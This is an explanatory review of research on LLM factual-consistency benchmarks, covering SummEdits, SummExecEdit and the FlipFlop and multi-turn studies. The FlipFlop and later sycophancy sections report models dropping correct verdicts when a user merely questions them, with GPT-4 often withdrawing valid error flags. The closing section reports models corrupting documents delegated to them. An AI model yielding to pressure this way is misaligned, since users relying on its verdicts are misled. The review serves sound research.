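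Errors were easier to detect when a summary contained more types of edit. The average score rose from 59.2% with one type to 62.5% with two, 69.2% with three and 74.1% with all four. This makes sense for a yes/no task, since a detector needs to notice only one of the errors. Laban and colleagues conclude that a harder benchmark could use a single type of edit per summary. Such a benchmark would have been only a little harder for GPT-4, which still scored 81.0% on summaries with one type.

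### What the human annotators could see

In the paper's best-known result, GPT-4 scored 82.4%, compared with 90.9% for humans. But the annotators had more information than GPT-4. The paper's appendix shows that their screen displayed the document beside the original summary. Once an annotator had checked that summary, the edited versions appeared below it, with the deleted words still visible beside their replacements. GPT-4 received only the document and one edited summary, with no marks showing which words had changed.

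Laban and colleagues also ran a version of the test with the seed summary added to the end of the document. In this fairer comparison, GPT-4's score rose to 88.9%, only two points below the human estimate. On Shakespeare, it scored 96.6%, against a human estimate of 96.9%. On US bills, its score rose from 71.1% to 85.5%, so its main difficulty there had been finding the relevant detail in the legal text.

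Even this comparison slightly favours the annotators, who knew that the seed was correct and saw the changes marked. The scoring also favoured them, because the human estimate comes from the samples with several annotations and so measures how well the annotators agreed with labels that they and their colleagues had set.

Laban and colleagues used the seed-summary test to show that a high score was achievable, and they attributed the difficulty to matching a summary to its document "without knowing that it has been edited". That fairly describes the models' task, and anyone who uses a detector in practice is in the same situation. But nobody measured how well people do under the same conditions. They would probably score below 90.9%, since AggreFact's annotators worked without a verified seed and missed dozens of errors that GPT-4 found.

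### One editing model and artificial errors

Laban and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark may favour models that resemble GPT-3.5-turbo, which wrote all the edits. They tried several LLMs, but most rewrote the whole summary when told to change a few words, and only ChatGPT and GPT-4 could follow the instruction. They recommend that future benchmarks use a more varied group of editing models. GPT-3.5-turbo itself had no obvious advantage, scoring less than a point above Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

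GPT-3.5-turbo also wrote the seeds in five domains. Laban and colleagues report that the origin of the seeds made no difference to the models' performance. GPT-4 averaged 84.7% in those five domains and 80.0% in the others, but estimated human performance was also about three points higher in those five, so they were probably easier.

A more basic objection is that the errors are artificial. The mistakes a summarizer makes by accident may be quite different from those a model introduces on instruction. Laban and colleagues reply that SummEdits tests whether models can detect errors and was not meant to measure how often summarizers make them. This only partly answers the objection, because a detector that does well on artificial errors may still do badly on natural ones.

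Some evidence suggests that this happens. In the preprint version of the paper, *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (2023), Laban and colleagues tested detectors on 150 examples from FactCC's artificial data. SummaC scored 96.8%, and GPT-4 scored 91.3% with the same kind of short prompt. SummaC-Conv learned from data of this kind, so its success there is weak evidence that it can detect other errors. SummEdits has the advantage of more varied edits, which come from a language model. Still, DAE ranked first on AggreFact but third from last among the 13 detectors on SummEdits. Some of that difference may come from AggreFact's faulty labels and some from the new domains, but the two benchmarks clearly don't measure quite the same ability.

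### Newer models

The latest scores in the project's repository date from December 2023. By then Salesforce had added Claude 2.1 (74.4%) and Gemini Pro (75.5%). GPT-4 still led with 82.1%, slightly below its score in the paper. There appear to be no full-benchmark scores for models released in 2025 or 2026, so the gap between GPT-4 and the human estimate applies only to the models of 2023.

Researchers still use the data, mostly for other purposes. Laban and colleagues suggested turning SummEdits into a test of error correction, and *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries* (2025) did this with the 819 news summaries and GPT-4o-mini. *PrefixNLI* (2025) cut the summaries off at different points to test whether a detector can spot an error while a model is still writing the sentence.

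The closest thing to a current score comes from Asgari and colleagues, who were studying how instructions affect LLM judges. They used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to classify 146 summaries from the chat and meeting domains, half of them consistent. It correctly labeled 91.1% of the consistent summaries and 76.0% of the inconsistent ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 83.6%. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 82.9% on chats and 80.4% on meetings. That is surprisingly little progress for three years, but the prompts differed, and with only 73 summaries of each kind, the new figure could easily be off by five points in either direction.

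Some of the remaining errors may reflect disagreement about how strict to be. Asgari and colleagues had Sonnet 5.5 apply a ten-question checklist, and it caught 83.6% of the inconsistent summaries but passed only 76.7% of the consistent ones. They then showed Claude Opus 5.5 the human labels for 46 of the summaries and had it revise the checklist. The revised version allowed plausible interpretations, such as a remark on what a set of ratings suggests, because the annotators had accepted them. It also rejected claims that a group had agreed on something that only one person had said. On the other 100 summaries, balanced accuracy rose from 76% to 80%.

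## Whether models can explain their verdicts and stand by them

A yes/no score counts a verdict as correct even if the model gave the wrong reason for it. Laban and colleagues checked for this in the May 2023 preprint of the SummEdits paper, though the conference version omits the study. They picked 150 examples by hand from FactCC's artificial data. The summary sentence was accurate in 25. The other 125 each contained one of five errors, with 25 examples of each: a wrong date, name, number or pronoun, or a negation.

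Each model was asked for a verdict and a reason. When a model rejected an inconsistent sentence, an annotator who did not know the model's identity labelled the explanation as entirely correct, partially correct, missing, unrelated or incorrect. Sixteen LLMs supplied more than 3,600 explanations. More than one person labelled about 200 of them, with a kappa of 0.72, a moderate level of agreement.

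In one example, an article reports that Mary Berry would not follow her baking show to Channel 4 because she was loyal to the BBC, and the summary calls her "he". GPT-4 identified the wrong pronoun. Claude 1.3 did too, but it also objected to the remark about loyalty, which is in the article. Alpaca-13B claimed the article never mentions Berry's announcement. Yes/no scoring would give all three answers the same mark.

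Nine of the sixteen models correctly explained a summary's error less than 10% of the time. Only Bard, Claude 1.3 and GPT-4 did so more than half the time. GPT-3.5-turbo had a higher balanced accuracy than Claude 1.3 with a short prompt (84.3% against 76.4%) but gave only about half as many correct explanations. Davinci-003 and MPT-7B-Chat both explained roughly a fifth to a quarter of the errors correctly. When they failed, Davinci-003 was much more likely to give no reason, while MPT-7B-Chat tended to give a plausible but wrong one, which is worse for a reader who relies on the explanation.

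Laban and colleagues then told the models to look for one type of error and ignore the other four. They used only the 125 inconsistent examples, so a model that flagged everything would find all 25 errors of the requested type, and 20% of its flags would be right. Most models came close to these results. When GPT-4 looked for wrong names, it found 96% of them, but only 20.5% of its flags were right. Laban and colleagues concluded that the models could not tell error types apart. That seems too strong for GPT-4, which explained more than half of the errors correctly. The prompt required it to pass summaries with obvious mistakes of the other types, and it may have failed to follow such an odd instruction.

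SummaC scored 96.8% on the same 150 examples, catching every error except a fifth of the wrong pronouns. Laban and colleagues refer to the detector only as "SummaC", so it is unclear whether they used SummaC-Conv, the version trained on artificial errors of this kind.

### SummExecEdit: scoring the explanation as well

Thorat, Laban and Wu (2024) made the explanation part of the benchmark in *SummExecEdit*. They also wanted subtler errors than those in SummEdits, where the editing model rewrote the whole summary and often changed several things at once. In an *executable edit*, the model outputs the exact phrase to replace, the new phrase, and a sentence or two on why the result is wrong. A program then makes the replacement, so the rest of the summary cannot change. The prompt forbids easy errors such as antonyms, negations and swapped names or numbers.

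In a pilot on about 100 SummEdits summaries, two of the researchers judged executable edits and ordinary rewrites without knowing which was which. They checked whether each edit was narrow, inconsistent with the document, subtle and well explained. Of Claude 3 Opus's executable edits, 48.6% passed all four checks, compared with 30.2% of its rewrites. For GPT-4 Turbo, the figures were 44.4% and 20.9%. The executable edits did better because more of them were subtle. Thorat and colleagues also present executable edits as more controlled, but by their own figures, Claude 3 Opus's executable edits were narrow enough slightly less often than its rewrites (92.0% against 97.1%).

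The full benchmark combines 2,121 inconsistent summaries with 2,120 consistent ones from SummEdits. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus made the inconsistent summaries with executable edits. Thorat and colleagues describe an automatic filter for trivial edits, but they do not describe a human check of every label. In the pilot, 6% to 8% of these two models' narrow edits did not make the summary inconsistent, so a similar share of the "inconsistent" half may be mislabeled.

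GPT-4o grades an explanation by comparing it with the one the editing model wrote, giving 1 if it is entirely correct, 0.5 if it is partially correct and 0 otherwise. These grades had a correlation of 0.83 with human grades, almost as high as the 0.89 between two people's grades. When GPT-4o had only the document and the edited summary, the correlation fell to 0.60. An LLM can apparently grade explanations well when it has the editing model's explanation to compare them with.

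The *joint score* multiplies detection (1 or 0) by the explanation grade for each inconsistent summary and averages the results. These are some of the 22 models:

| Model | Accuracy, all summaries | Inconsistent summaries detected | Explanation score | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 71.0% | 67.0% | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 72.8% | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o | 73.3% | 72.5% | 0.63 | 0.46 |
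| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69.0% | 43.1% | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.7% | 53.7% | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 58.5% | 67.6% | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.7% | 87.2% | 0.31 | 0.27 |

GPT-3.5-turbo detected as many inconsistent summaries as Claude 3 Opus but explained the inconsistencies much less well, as it had in the earlier study. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest accuracy because it was cautious about rejecting summaries. Its figures imply that it passed about 94% of the consistent ones, but the joint score doesn't reflect this because it ignores false alarms. The same calculation implies that Llama 3.1 8B rejected about 80% of the consistent summaries, and its joint score is low only because its explanations were poor.

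Even when the prompt told the models that a summary contained an error, the best model, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 0.71 for its explanations. Thorat and colleagues read 350 faulty explanations and found that 45.4% pointed to an unrelated part of the text. Another 28.9% identified the right error but added irrelevant objections, and 15.4% cited an omission, which is not an inconsistency. All these models are now at least a generation old, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models perform.

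### The FlipFlop experiment

A model that has found an error may still take back its verdict when a user questions it. Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Are You Sure?* on seven classification tasks, including SummEdits. They used 100 SummEdits summaries, five consistent and five inconsistent from each domain.

The exchange is short. A simulated user sets the task, and the model answers. The user then replies with one of five fixed challenges, such as "Are you sure?", and the model confirms or changes its answer. If the reply is too vague for a program to extract a verdict, the user asks for a final answer. The challenge is the same whether the model was right or wrong, so it contains no evidence about the document. The FlipFlop effect is the change in accuracy:

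$$\Delta FF = Acc_{final} - Acc_{init}$$

On a yes/no task, flipping a wrong answer makes it right. If a model starts with accuracy *a*, then flips a share *c* of its correct answers and a share *w* of its wrong ones, it ends with

$$Acc_{final} = a(1-c) + (1-a)w$$

If *c* and *w* are both one half, the final accuracy is 50% whatever the starting point. Models came close to this on SummEdits. On average, they flipped 48.8% of their answers, including 48.1% of the correct ones and 50.7% of the wrong ones, so the challenge hardly helped them tell the two apart. Their accuracy fell 15.7 points, from roughly 70% to the mid-50s.

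Across all seven tasks, the ten models flipped 46% of their answers and lost 17% in accuracy on average. GPT-4 lost 6.4 points and Claude 1.3 lost 35.1. The drop depended heavily on the wording of the challenge. It was 7.2 points after "Are you absolutely certain about that?" and 22.9 after "I don't think so, are you sure?" The second challenge states an opinion, and a model might reasonably treat a user's disagreement as a sign of error. Laban and colleagues suggest that models learn to do this because users in the training data mostly object when the model is wrong.

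They tested the idea by training Mistral-7B on 10,000 artificial conversations in which flipping was correct exactly half the time. The best version lost 3.8 points across all tasks and challenges, compared with 9.5 before training. The training data left out SummEdits and the two other hardest tasks, along with the three most damaging challenges. When these tasks and challenges were combined, the loss fell from 26.5 points to about 12 or 13. Training on a single task made the results worse, so the models needed a variety of tasks to learn anything general.

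On SummEdits, eight of the ten models flipped more often from "consistent" to "inconsistent" than the other way. Laban and colleagues suggest that these models were being cautious. But 94.5% of GPT-4's flips went from "inconsistent" to "consistent". That direction is more dangerous for anyone checking summaries, because a writer who disputes a genuine error might get the model to withdraw its objection. These figures are shares of all flips, so they depend on each model's first answers. A model that initially passes nearly every summary has few rejections to reverse.

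### Whether newer models still flip

Newer models still abandon correct answers. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and showed it an argument for a wrong option. GPT-5.1 switched to a wrong answer 23.4% of the time, and rates across the seven models ranged from 17.5% (Qwen3.5-35B) to 97.3% (Llama 3.1 8B). When GPT-5.1 was also told that it had written the argument itself, its rate rose to 30.4%. These rates are not comparable with FlipFlop's, because an argument gives the model a reason to change its answer. Nikeghbal and colleagues also switched off the models' reasoning modes, which may have made them easier to sway.

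Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, and added a control that FlipFlop lacked. They replayed each conversation without the user's objection and asked for the answer again, so they could subtract the flips that happen anyway. On moral dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its verdict 25.5 percentage points more often than in the control when the user fairly confidently stated the opposite view, but only 4.0 points more often when the user mildly questioned the answer. Claude Opus 5 showed no increase. Across models, susceptibility to one kind of pressure barely predicted susceptibility to the other. FlipFlop mixes the two, since the user states disagreement in some of its challenges and only asks in others.

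Flipping can also improve an answer. On arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often reworked the calculation under pressure, and it was far more likely to give up wrong answers than correct ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly flipped without showing any work, and when the user stated an opposing view, it was more likely to give up correct answers than wrong ones. A plain flip rate would hide this difference. FlipFlop's accuracy measure, ΔFF, captures part of it, but Laban and colleagues point out that a model that never changes its answer gets a perfect score of 0.

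Huang and Zhang also found that pressure tends to push yes/no answers towards "no". This might explain some of the flips to "inconsistent" in FlipFlop, which Laban and colleagues interpreted as caution. The evidence is mixed, since only five of the ten models flipped more often to "no" on FlipFlop's yes/no questions about consumer contracts. Neither of the 2026 studies used summaries, so we don't know how often today's models would flip on SummEdits.

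### Longer conversations and delegated work

Laban's later research moved to conversations in which the user supplies new information. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) splits complete instructions into small pieces. For example, a maths problem about making snowballs becomes a vague opening question, followed by the number made per hour, the target number and the melting rate. An LLM playing the user reveals at most one piece per turn.

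Laban and colleagues ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 LLMs on six tasks. When models received an instruction in pieces over several turns, their performance averaged 39% lower, in relative terms, than when they received it all at once. Models given all the pieces in one message kept 95% of their original performance, so rewording was not the main cause of the drop. Each conversation was run ten times to separate *aptitude*, a model's score in its best runs (the 90th percentile), from *unreliability*, the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability more than doubled. Models often guessed at missing details, answered too early and then relied on the faulty answer.

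One of the six tasks takes its instructions from Laban's earlier summarization work, Summary of a Haystack, a benchmark in which a model must answer a query by summarizing about twenty documents with citations. Splitting the instructions cut GPT-4.1's score on this task from 26.5 to 13.3 out of 100. The score measures how much relevant information the summary covers and whether its citations are right, and it does not use SummaC or SummEdits.

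FlipFlop is directly connected to SummEdits because it uses the same summaries and labels, and SummExecEdit reuses SummEdits' documents and consistent edits. The connection between FlipFlop and the 2025 study is a matter of interpretation. Both simulate a user and find that models do worse over several turns than in a single one, but the failures are almost opposite. Models give up correct answers too easily in FlipFlop, while they hold on to wrong ones in the 2025 study's longer conversations.

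ICLR (2026), a major machine-learning conference, named the 2025 study one of its outstanding papers. Laban's team has since repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the drop shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute the explanation, attributing the drop to a gap between what users mean and what models understand. They report that a method that targets this gap recovers much of the loss.

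In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) returned to small errors in long texts, using new data. They gave models pairs of editing tasks that should cancel out, such as splitting an accounting ledger into separate files by category and then merging them again. Any difference from the original document is an error, so nobody has to label anything. After 20 such edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had corrupted about 25% of the content on average, mostly through a few severe errors. Laban and colleagues wrote a separate scoring program for each of the 52 kinds of document, partly because general similarity measures missed too much. One of the judges they tried, GPT-5.4, gave ratings that agreed only moderately with the programs' scores.
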